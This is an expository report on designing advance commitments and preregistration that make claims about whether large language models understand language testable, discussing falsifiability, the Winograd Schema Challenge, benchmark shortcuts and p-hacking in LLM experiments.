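# Designing Advance Commitments That Make Claims About AI Understanding Testable

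## What an advance commitment about AI understanding is

An advance commitment is a public, dated statement of what someone predicts, how they will test it and how they will interpret each possible outcome, made before anyone knows the result. Scientists make one when they register an experiment before running it. Bettors do too, as when a blogger and one of his readers bet in 2022 on whether image generators would be able to compose a scene as requested within three years. Such commitments are useful in the argument over whether AI systems understand anything, because people on both sides can usually find an explanation for a test result once they have seen it.

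### The dispute

The argument is mostly about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict hidden pieces of text from enormous collections of writing. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how LLMs divided AI researchers, who used to agree that their systems did not understand the data they processed, mainly because the systems made unpredictable, unhumanlike errors and generalised poorly. One side was impressed by how much LLMs could do. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM did well on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that supposedly measured language understanding, with PaLM often matching or beating people, and results kept improving as developers enlarged the models and their training data. The other side pointed to the remaining errors and argued that predicting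 words teaches a network the form of language but not the meaning, since the network has no experience or mental model of the things the words are about. On this view, anyone who sees understanding in fluent output has fallen for the Eliza effect, the human tendency (named after a simple 1960s chatbot) to attribute a mind to a machine that shows a hint of humanlike language.

Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 poll of 480 researchers in natural-language processing. 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model that learns only from text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The question was about what is possible in principle, so we can infer little from the answers about what the respondents thought of any model they had used.

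Those models are now several generations old, but the division remains. In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) used a thought experiment to argue that LLMs cannot tie words to definite concepts and so cannot understand their own dialogues. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the two camps inflationism, which holds that at least some attributions of mentality to LLMs are accurate or appropriate, and deflationism, which denies this. This report calls someone a skeptic if they deny that a given AI system understands in the sense under dispute, and a proponent if they affirm it. These labels apply to one system at a time, so the same person can be a skeptic about one model and a proponent about its successor.

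Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. If they are right, there will always be new successes to cite as evidence that AI understands and new failures to cite as evidence that it doesn't.

The claims themselves are also loose. Mitchell and Krakauer quote Browning and LeCun's claim that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it is trained. They also quote Agüera y Arcas, who concluded after talking to Google's LaMDA model that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". Neither statement includes a test, a score or a date, and it is hard to think of a result that would oblige whoever made it to withdraw it.

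### How a failed prediction gets rescued

Even if a skeptic names a test and the model passes it, the skeptic can still reply that passing it never required understanding.

Sometimes that is true. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a benchmark, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, in which each question gives a short argument and two statements, and the solver picks the statement consistent with the argument. One argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The solver must choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, an early Google language model, scored close to human level. A research group then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When researchers altered the dataset so that these cues no longer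 worked, BERT's score fell to roughly what guessing would give. BERT had been using a shortcut, a regularity in the questions that leads to right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure.

Mitchell and Krakauer also suggest that any such test may contain correlations that are too complex for people to notice but that let much larger models score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. That is possible, but a skeptic could give the same reply to any test a model passes, which should make the skeptic uneasy about using it.

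When a model fails, the proponent can likewise reply that it had the ability but the testers asked badly, and this too is sometimes true. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a subject shows on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that failure on a test always means a missing competence, because factors outside the competence can hide it. In a 2024 study by Hu and Frank, which Melanie Mitchell describes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, several fairly small language models did poorly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical, yet the probabilities they assigned to sentences showed that they could tell the difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports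 that on a false-belief test, which checks whether the solver can follow what a character wrongly believes, a model that cannot answer in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability.

Both replies can even be right about the same models. Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3 and two competing models a set of puzzles called ConceptARC, each built around a basic concept such as inside and outside. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. When the models received the grids as text and produced the right answer, they gave the intended rule only about 70% of the time, against about 90% for people, so their scores overstated how well they had grasped the concepts. When the models received the grids as images they did badly, but in some cases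 they stated the right rule and then got something unrelated wrong, such as the dimensions of the grid, so the scores understated what they had grasped.

A proponent can also reply that the next model will pass. This reply is different because the proponent concedes that the tested system failed and moves the claim to a system that nobody can test yet. That claim may well come true, but it is a new prediction and needs its own terms.

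None of these replies is evasive in itself, but people risk nothing by making them after the event, and they look for them selectively. Few proponents, for instance, look for shortcuts in a test that their favourite model has just passed. It therefore matters whether the reply was available beforehand and whether the person who relies on it said so then. A skeptic who suspects that a test has shortcuts can say so before the score is known. But if a pass is just as probable on the skeptic's view as on the proponent's, then so is a failure, and the skeptic can no longer cite a failure as evidence. The likelihood ratio (how many times more probable a result is on one view than on the other) is one in either case. Likewise, a proponent who thinks that prompts matter can supply the prompt before the test.

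### Falsifiability and its complications

Philosophers of science worked on this problem long before there were language models. Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out some possible observation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his favourite contrast, between general relativity and psychoanalysis. Einstein's general relativity and Newton's mechanics predicted different amounts by which the sun would shift the apparent positions of stars during an eclipse, so Arthur Eddington's 1919 measurement was bound to contradict at least one of them. Psychoanalysis made no prediction that could fail in this way. If a man pushes a child into the water to drown it, the analyst explains the act by repression; if another man dives in to save the child, the analyst explains that by sublimation of the same desire. A skeptic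 who attributes every passed test to mimicry and counts every failure as confirmation also holds an unfalsifiable view, as does a proponent who credits every pass to understanding and blames every failure on the prompt.

In the preprint *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro (2026) turns Popper's demand into a challenge to skeptics. He asks them to imagine that LLMs keep improving as they have, and to say at what point they would concede. The answer must be operational (a test that someone could run, with a measurable outcome), consistent (it would also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal) and specified in advance. Gilestro is arguing for one side, but he grants that an individual objection about shortcuts or training data can be valid, and he objects only when skeptics use such objections wholesale. The same challenge can apply to proponents, who could be asked which failure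 would change their minds and whether they would accept the same excuses for a person as they do for a model.

Falsifiability alone doesn't get us very far, however, because a prediction never tests a claim on its own. This is the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the logician W. V. O. Quine. Take a skeptic who predicts that a model will score below 60% on some test. The prediction rests on at least three statements:

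- C, the claim: the model does not understand arguments.
- L, the linking assumption: a system that does not understand arguments will score below 60% on this test.
- A, everything else: the scoring is correct, the software works, and there is no contamination, meaning that neither the test questions nor close copies of them are in the model's training data.

If the model scores 85%, at least one of C, L and A is false, but the score alone doesn't show which. A skeptic can reject L by saying the test never required understanding, or reject A by suspecting contamination, and keep C either way. The proponent's bundle works the same way. Its C is that the model understands, its L is that a system that understands will score at least 60%, and its A includes the assumption that the prompt is fair. After a score of 30%, the proponent usually rejects A.

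Popper knew that scientists do this, and he objected only to ad hoc hypotheses, which save a theory without yielding a new prediction that could fail. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. That hypothesis did yield a new prediction, because they could calculate where the planet had to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune.

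Imre Lakatos built a more forgiving account on this distinction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains. He thought that scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of central theses that its members will not give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when a prediction fails. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered a better one. He judged a programme by its series of revisions. A programme is progressive if its revisions predict new and unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the revisions predict nothing new or if the new predictions keep failing. His example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, whose defenders met each failed forecast with an explanation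 "cooked up after the event".

By this standard the shortcut explanation of BERT's score was a good revision. It came after the result, but it implied that the score would collapse once the cues were removed, which could have proved false. Mitchell's essay has a longer example from developmental psychology. In 2007 researchers reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they varied the bounce, infants preferred whichever puppet appeared with it. The original paper's first author replied in 2015, with new experiments, that the critics' scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Each later explanation was good by the same standard, because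 it led to an experiment that could have gone the other way. But the process took seventeen years, and agreeing at the start on what the climber would do at the top of the hill would probably have saved some of them.

Given Lakatos's leniency, a commitment can't reasonably require someone to abandon a whole view of machine understanding over one test. But the parties can use it to fix L, and as much of A as they can think of, before they know the score, so that fewer free revisions are left afterwards.

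### The parts of a commitment

A full commitment has eight parts, and each of them takes away a particular excuse.

| Part | What it fixes | The excuse it takes away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Which system, and which sense of "understand" | "I meant a deeper kind of understanding." |
| Linking assumption | Why this claim implies this performance on this test | "The test never needed understanding." |
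| Test | The questions, or the procedure for producing them, and the scoring | "Those were the wrong questions." |
| Threshold | The score that separates one outcome from the other | "That's close enough." |
| System and harness | The exact model version, and the software around it: tools, memory, prompts, number of attempts | "A better prompt would have done it." |
| Date | The day by which the test takes place | "Just wait." |
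| Judge | The person or panel who applies the rules to unclear cases | "By my reading, I won." |
| Agreed consequence | What each side will concede after each outcome | "Interesting, but it changes nothing." |

The linking assumption and the agreed consequence are the easiest parts to leave out. A forecast that some model will score 80% on some benchmark by June can specify all the other parts and still settle nothing about understanding that the loser must accept. Commitments should also specify the system more carefully than they usually do. Gilestro points out that people use "LLM" for a bare pre-trained model, a chat-tuned one, an agent with tools and a finished product, among other things, so a claim about one of these can easily be tested on another.

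Forecasters call the written rules for deciding whether a prediction came true its resolution criteria. The test, the threshold, the date and the judge mostly belong there. Scientists usually use preregistration, which means lodging the hypotheses, methods and analysis in a time-stamped record before the data exist. This separates confirmatory work, which tests a prediction fixed in advance, from exploratory work, which looks through results for patterns. Both kinds of work are valuable, and the group that noticed the word "not" in BERT's benchmark was exploring. But a pattern chosen because it appeared in the data will naturally fit those data, so only new data, such as the altered dataset, can test it.

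Mitchell thinks contamination happens rather often, and guarding against it requires some control over the test questions. A held-out test set consists of questions written in advance and kept from developers and out of training data. A fresh test set consists of questions written or generated after the claim was made or after the model finished training.

A promise about the next model can take the form of a conditional prediction of what will happen if developers make a specified change, such as using more computing power in training or adopting a new training method. Skeptics and proponents can also design the whole study together, usually with a neutral party, after each side has stated its predictions. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration.

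## Turning a claim about understanding into a prediction that can fail

The linking assumption between a claim about understanding and a test score usually consists of several smaller assumptions, and each of them can fail.

### From a claim to a score

Take containment, the everyday knowledge that a thing won't fit into a container that is too small for it. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, point out that the same facts hold for a trophy in a suitcase and for a quart of milk in a bottle, and that they matter equally for following a story about packing and for programming a robot to load containers. Suppose a skeptic says that some model does not understand containment. She can get from there to a score in three steps:

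1. The model does not understand containment, so it cannot reliably tell, in situations that are new to it, whether the object or the container is the wrong size. *This assumes that understanding is the only way to get such cases right.*
2. It cannot reliably tell, so it will often choose wrongly when a short written question asks which thing is too big or too small. *This assumes that no cue in the wording gives the answer away and that the model has not seen the questions before.*
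3. It will often choose wrongly, so it will score below 75% on 100 two-choice questions. *This assumes that "often" means more than one question in four.* A guesser would score about 50%, and people score around 95% on comparable questions.

Together these assumptions amount to the claim that a system without understanding will score low. This is logically equivalent to saying that a high score shows understanding, so a skeptic who commits to it has already agreed what would count against her. The proponent needs a different assumption, that a system with understanding will score high, which fails if a confusing format or a bad prompt can lower the score. Neither assumption implies the other, so if the parties write down only one, one of the two possible outcomes will leave the dispute unresolved.

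### Claims that predict no behavior

Some claims about understanding have no implications for test results. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but on Searle's view nothing in it does. The thought experiment assumes that the answers are good, so no test of them could be evidence for or against his view. Test results also can't settle whether understanding requires a conscious experience that makes no difference to a system's output, or whether, as Mitchell and Krakauer suggest is possible, talk of understanding in LLMs is a category error. These views may be true, but people who hold them should not offer commitments about test scores, because they could not lose one whatever the scores were.

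Whether a claim about mechanism predicts behavior depends on what else the skeptic assumes. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that people understand things through compact causal models, more like Newton's account of the planets than a huge table of correlations. The claim that LLMs have no such models does not by itself imply any particular test score. But Mitchell and Krakauer also report the argument that such models may enable abilities that purely statistical systems lack, such as learning a concept from a few examples or reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. A skeptic who accepts that argument can use it as a linking assumption to predict how LLMs will score on tests of those abilities. If the skeptic thinks that statistics might produce the same abilities, testing the claim would require looking inside the model.

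Developers also make claims about mechanism. In *The Testability Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 59 popular open-source projects whose developers call them cognitive architectures, systems that connect LLMs to modules with names like "theory-of-mind engine". Only one project included runnable criteria for refuting its own claims. The researchers checked documentation and file listings but ran none of the software, so the result reflects developers' habits and doesn't measure what their systems can do.

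### How much a result should count

Suppose the two sides have agreed on the containment test and count a score below 75% as a failure. The skeptic puts the probability of failure at 0.90, and the proponent puts it at 0.15. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6, so an onlooker who began at even odds should move to 6 to 1 in the skeptic's favor, or 86%. The skeptic gives success a probability of 0.10 and the proponent gives it 0.85, so a success would lower the onlooker's confidence in the skeptic's view to about 11%.

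If there is a 40% chance that the test does not measure understanding at all, and in that case a pass and a failure are equally likely whoever is right, the skeptic's probability of a failure becomes 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The proponent's becomes 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.29.

| | Test certainly measures understanding | 40% chance that it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood ratio for a failure | 6 | about 2.6 |
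| Confidence in the skeptic's view after a failure | 86% | 72% |
| Confidence in the skeptic's view after a success | 11% | 27% |

Bolder predictions would not fix this. Even if the skeptic were certain of a failure and the proponent certain of a success, doubt about the test would limit the ratio to 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The parties should therefore agree on the linking assumption before they work on thresholds.

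They also need to agree on it before the result, because even a sincere person will doubt the test more after losing. On these numbers, someone who is sure that the model does not understand, and sees it pass, should be 77% confident that the test was no good. A proponent who is equally sure of the opposite should be 69% confident of the same thing after a failure. Both are reasoning fairly, but it would be cheating to apply the 40% only when the result is unwelcome. An onlooker who starts out 50% confident that the model does not understand, and who takes failures at full strength but discounts successes, will end at 86% after a failure or 27% after a success. The average is about 57%, so he could expect to become more skeptical just by running the test, whatever the model was like.

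*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarizes a related standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, under which a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would very probably have exposed any flaw. For the proponent's claim, the probability of exposing a flaw is the skeptic's figure of 0.90, or 0.74 if we allow for doubts about the test.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

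A machine passes the Turing test if an interrogator can't tell its typed conversation from a person's. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement, which Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) describe at length in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. In each question, the program must identify what a pronoun refers to. In one, a trophy won't go into a suitcase "because it's too big", and "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes to the suitcase. The program receives one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a trick that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the first noun, will be right only half the time. The questions also had to be easy for people and "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistic about a large body of text would reliably answer them.

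The authors were unusually clear about their linking assumption, which was that a solver has to work out what is going on in the sentence to do better than guessing. Their strongest claim was that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense that we reserve for people. They preferred a weaker version, that it is doing something we would say shows thinking in people. They also dismissed Searle's room, arguing that a system that produced such complex behavior without understanding would probably not fit inside the universe.

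Programs did badly at first. Six systems entered a 2016 contest that began with 60 similar pronoun questions, mostly from books. The best scored 58%, too low for a prize or a second round, according to *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the contest's web page. Scores jumped in 2019. Kocijan and colleagues list 72.5% in May on a standard set of 273 sentences, 89.0% in June on a related set called WNLI, and 90.1% in November on the standard set. The successful systems were language models that had learned to predict words from a lot of text and that researchers had then fine-tuned (trained further) on pronoun questions. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored the 90.1% and fits on an ordinary laptop. Anyone who denies that it understands must therefore also give up the reply to Searle, at least for this test.

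Two of the original authors, Davis and Morgenstern, do deny it. They co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Vid Kocijan, who built the system that scored 72.5%. The paper concludes that solving the schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, let alone intelligence. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) agrees, and compares the challenge to the Turing test because both have weaknesses that a system can exploit without humanlike intelligence.

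### A moved goalpost or a discovered flaw?

The standard set of 273 sentences did have flaws. Another group had shown in 2018 that simple word associations give away the answers to 37 of them. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, which people say of roofs far more often than of trees. But a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these 37 can't account for RoBERTa's 90%. The set had also been on the web for years, although Levesque and colleagues had asked for a hidden one. Its availability online doesn't fully explain the high scores either, because the test questions in WNLI came from an unreleased collection.

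Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, gave a broader explanation for the scores: lax evaluation, leftover cues in the datasets, and knowledge that had leaked in from large training sets. When they changed the task, the training and the scoring to correct for these, existing models did significantly worse. This tested the explanation, because the scores might not have dropped. The result covers only fine-tuned systems, however, as Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't show whether the explanation holds for later models that solved the schemas without fine-tuning.

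The authors also gave up a more basic assumption, that a machine would need common-sense knowledge to resolve the pronouns because people seem to need it. In 2022 they called this a mistake and wrote that their arguments for treating the challenge as a stand-in for common sense and for intelligence were "not solid enough, and both turned out to be false". That seems more like admitting a failed prediction than changing the standard afterward, since they said which assumption had failed and that it had been their own. Their next proposal is harder to defend. They doubt that any benchmark made of many small instances of one simple task can test common sense, and they recommend free-form answers or interactive probing, with no passing score. A proponent could reasonably complain that this leaves the next system nothing definite to pass.

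The 2012 paper had left room for the dispute. It says that if statistical methods work better, "so be it", but also that systems using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything that simulates reasoning, do not conform to "the spirit of the test". Whether a language model is acceptable on these terms depends on whether it has picked up world knowledge from its training text, which is more or less what the test was meant to measure.

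Outsiders had foreseen the problem. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would inspire clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Because he objected before anyone had a result, he did not need to find an excuse in 2019. He also could not have cited the poor scores of 2016 as evidence, since he expected engineers to beat the test without understanding. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the challenge's designers whether a success would, by itself, convince them that a system was intelligent. The challenge lacked an agreed consequence, which a written answer to his question would have supplied.

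### Bender and Koller's prompts

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that language models learn form without meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and understanding as recovering the intention from the expression. They argue that a system that learns only to predict text cannot learn this relation, however much text it gets, because it never observes the intentions.

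Bender and Koller illustrate this with a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns to predict one islander's replies, and then cuts the cable and takes his place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller gave her message to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They also tried a longer prompt and published the first five completions, which included advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

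They also had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". In five attempts it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no answer. They concluded that the problem is beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". This prediction is better than the one about the bear because the problem has a right answer and the prediction covers a whole class of systems. They never specified what a helpful reply about the bear would contain.

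Today's chatbots can easily add three and five and give sensible advice about bears. Nobody seems to have published a controlled rerun of these exact prompts, although it would take little effort. The closest test is a harder sum that Davis gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in the same year as Bender and Koller's paper. In it, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. According to *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), the model correctly answered seven in 2020 and wrongly answered five in 2022. A single item can't establish an ability or its absence, but the first answer was at least a sign that the claim about any pure language model might fail.

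A chatbot's success doesn't strictly refute the claim, because Bender and Koller mean only systems trained solely to predict strings, and developers also train chatbots on human feedback, among other things. Bender and Koller also count some text as more than form. Java code on GitHub contains unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its expected outputs, and they say that a learner able to interpret these has "partial grounding". By that reasoning, a page of worked sums might provide partial grounding too, in which case it is hard to name a large model that the claim covers.

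Their treatment of translation is more instructive. They acknowledge that their conclusion would be in doubt if models that had learned from text in two languages, without any example translations, came to translate as well as ordinary systems do. But they then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. They are candid in advance that they would give up the assumption linking translation to understanding and keep their claim, so translation would not be a useful test of it.

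### Limiting the competence excuse in advance

Either side can use the gap between competence and performance as an excuse. In a typical exchange, Hofstadter and a colleague asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions, which it answered as if they made sense. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* replied that the prompt implied that every question had an answer and that, within one session, each bad answer made the next more likely. Davis then ran his own questions with a prompt that told GPT-3 to answer "Yo be real" to nonsense and "I don't know" where it lacked the answer. He included three worked examples to help the model and reported every question he ran with that prompt. This was a fair way to treat the excuse, but it would have been fairer still if the model's defenders had supplied the prompt and agreed to stand by it.

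A commitment can require the proponent to choose the prompt, examples and settings, try them out on practice questions that don't count, and then fix them. It should also fix the number of attempts. On a two-choice question, a pure guesser will be right at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time, so success with "the right prompt" is weak evidence that the model can do the task if the proponent picks the prompt after seeing the answers. The containment test could also include control questions that state the answer outright ("The trophy is too big. What is too big?"). If the model fails those, something is wrong with the format and the parties cancel the test. If it passes them and fails the rest, the proponent can't blame the format.

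The skeptic should also have to name her suspicions and a check for each. If she suspects that the model relies on cues in the wording, the testers can delete the part of each sentence that says what failed to fit into what. A model that still scores well on the shortened questions is using cues. If it scores about 50% on those but still does well on the full questions, she can no longer attribute its success to such cues.

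Both sides should also settle which old questions they will reuse, because retesting only the old failures would miss answers that have become wrong. When Davis reran about half of his 2020 prompts in 2022, GPT-3's success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%, because it failed some prompts that it had previously passed.

### Do claims of AI reasoning fail Popper's test?

The critics discussed so far mostly say that language models fail tests of understanding. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, objects that claims of reasoning and scientific discovery aren't open to a proper test. An earlier version, *The Refutability Gap*, appeared in January 2026. When a model produces a proof, Mossel argues, it may have reasoned its way there or reproduced someone's work without credit, and outsiders can't tell which. They can't search the training data for an earlier source, or repeat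 the experiment if the developer has updated the model. They seldom get the full transcript, so they don't know how much the human contributed. They also rarely hear about failed attempts, or about what the same researchers would have achieved without AI. He concludes that such claims don't satisfy Popper's refutability principle, and he wants developers to publish the training code, the data, the model and the transcript for any discovery they attribute to an AI system.

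The practical complaints are sound, but the conclusion is too strong. Anyone who finds an earlier publication of a proof refutes the claim that the proof is new. In a similar case that Mossel himself describes, researchers claimed in 2023 that an AI system called GNoME (not a language model) had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures, and two materials scientists later showed that many were unstable or were trivial variations on known compounds. Outsiders can't confirm that a proof is new, since its source may be in data they can't search, but Popper never required that a claim be confirmed.

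The rival claim, that the model copied its output from somewhere in its training data, is harder to refute. Without access to the data, a failed search can't show that no source exists. Publishing the data would help both sides, but a search could still miss the source because, as Mossel notes, it might be in different words or another language.

Some of what he asks for is easy to provide and belongs in any commitment: an exact model version, complete transcripts and a count of all attempts. He thinks transcripts are the easiest of his four items to obtain, since researchers can run their own experiments. The problem of unreported failures nearly disappears if a laboratory states its claim in advance. For example, it could name ten open problems beforehand and report what its model did with all ten, without publishing any training data.

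## Preregistering predicted failures

A skeptic can preregister a failure by filing the questions, the scoring method and the score she expects with a registry such as AsPredicted. Psychologists can rely on preregistration because their data don't exist yet. Nobody can find out how 200 volunteers will answer without recruiting them, which takes time and money. But a released language model will answer the same questions right away for a few cents. The skeptic can privately try fifty wordings, find one the model gets wrong, and then register that failure as a prediction.

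### The choices an experimenter can exploit

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices that experimenters can adjust until they get the result they want. They include the model and its version, the wording and order of the prompt, the tools and memory available, the number of retries and the treatment of refusals. A skeptic who wants the model to fail can limit the length of its answer so that it runs out of room to reason, or count every refusal as an error. A proponent can rerun the questions it got wrong or relax the criteria for a correct answer.

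To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested LLMs for anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull a later estimate toward it. She combined nine models, three background instructions, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions of one experiment. For each version she computed an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and typically falls between 0.3 and 0.6 for people. The results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could pick defensible versions and report that LLMs anchor like people, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. Testing several models doesn't prevent this if the researcher chooses which three of the nine to report. Some of the spread presumably reflects real differences between models and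 questions, and Vaccaro offers the exercise only as an illustration.

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, because the expense of human studies used to discourage people from searching for a result, whereas with models only an advance commitment can discourage it.

In Vaccaro's registration template, the researcher states the exact model version, the settings, the limits on tokens and retries, and the full text of every prompt. She also states how she will handle refusals and garbled answers and, if another LLM will grade the responses, which one and with what instructions. If she plans to try several prompts or models, she lists and reports them all. The plan may branch if she writes down the branches beforehand. One of Vaccaro's examples is to switch to harder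 questions from a backup set if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. That is sensible in an ordinary study, but in a test of a predicted failure it would favor the skeptic, since switching to harder questions whenever the model does well will probably produce a failure eventually. The skeptic should have to count the pilot result as a success for the model before switching.

The template's most useful field for this dispute covers pilot testing. It records how many prompts the researcher tried, on which models, and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. Suppose each wording has a 10% chance of producing a failing score for reasons unrelated to understanding. Someone who tries fifteen independent wordings has a 79% chance of finding at least one spurious failure. Vaccaro doesn't consider fifteen attempts misconduct, but readers need to know about them. She also concedes that a dishonest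 researcher can lie when filling in this field, although shared logs make that riskier.

### Testing a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a protocol that depends less on honesty. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. Under the protocol, a researcher can try whatever she likes on current models. She then registers one finished procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the procedure on the first qualifying model released. She can't have tuned her prompts on that model, because it wasn't available when she registered.

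The rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply. In their registration, dated March 25, 2026, Thomas and colleagues accepted general-purpose conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI once they appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They excluded versions labeled mini, lite, nano or small, and special-purpose models, such as those for code or images. If two models came out together, the one OpenRouter listed first would count. If more than half of a model's answers were unusable, they would move on to the next model. They also recommend minimum standards, such as a benchmark score. A proponent should insist on one, because otherwise the skeptic may end up testing a weak model that happened to come out first. xAI's Grok 4.20 qualified six days after the registration. Over the ten months they studied, someone registering on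 a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for a qualifying model.

Thomas and colleagues evaluated the protocol on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, models labeled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-generated. These reviews predate widely available LLMs, so every "AI" label was treated as an error, and a rate of 3% or more counted as a successful manipulation. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was truly lower about half the time, so choosing it at least 53% of the time counted as a successful manipulation. The team ran eleven configurations on 20 models, 14 from before the registration and six from after it. Some configurations hinted at the desired answer, some changed how randomly the model chose its words, and some presented ten items at once.

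| | Reviews | Food diaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulations that worked on one model | 23 | 44 |
| Of these, failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Registered test: worked on the model before Grok 4.20 | 1 | 6 |
| Of these, failed on Grok 4.20 | 1 | 5 |

In the registered test, six of the seven manipulations did not carry over. The failure percentages need to be compared with a baseline. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration reached 53%, so a combination picked at random would have fallen short 76% of the time. A configuration that had reached 53% on one model fell short on the next 73% of the time, almost as often. Most of the successes were probably luck, since a model that tossed a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach 53% almost a third of the time. An ordinary significance test requires 59%, and only two of the 44 reached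 that.

Results on the review task carried over from one model to the next more often. Only 12% of usable combinations reached the 3% bar, but a configuration that reached it on one model reached it again on the next model 26% of the time. Four of the six repeats came from prompts that presented ten reviews at once. Waiting for a new model is a good way to discard lucky results, but it won't reliably discard results caused by a format that several models in a row handle badly.

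A protocol that discarded everything would also score well on these tasks, so Thomas and colleagues checked that theirs kept real effects. They resampled the diary pairs so that the second day was lower in 55% to 95% of them. The next model confirmed these effects about as often as a second run on the same model did.

### When a predicted failure disappears

The reviews from 2020 remain human-written whichever model reads them, so a manipulation that vanishes was never a real effect. Failure claims are harder to judge because the model's ability can change. Suppose a skeptic registers a set of containment questions on which the current model scores 40%, and the next model scores 90%. The proponent says the skeptic cherry-picked the questions, the skeptic says the old model lacked the ability and the new one has gained it, and the two scores fit both explanations.

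Cherry-picking can easily happen by accident. Suppose a model answers any containment question correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are random. A skeptic who tries 500 questions will see about 100 errors. If she registers those 100 questions as predicted failures and asks them again, the unchanged model will get about 80 of them right.

The parties can separate the explanations by adding two sets of questions. *Matched questions* are constructed the same way as the skeptic's selected ones, with the same length, format and intended difficulty, but someone else writes them and nobody tries them on a model before registration. *Control questions* look the same but don't require the disputed ability, like the ones in the previous section that state which thing is too big. The parties run both sets on the old model when they register, since its developer may later withdraw it, and on the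 new model when it comes out. The scores below are invented.

| Selected, old model | Matched, old → new | Control, old → new | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 85% → 88% | 95% → 96% | The skeptic's questions were unrepresentative |
| 40% | 45% → 90% | 94% → 96% | The new model is better at containment |
| 40% | 45% → 90% | 50% → 95% | The new model copes better with the format |
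| 40% | 45% → 48% | 95% → 96% | The failure was real and has persisted |

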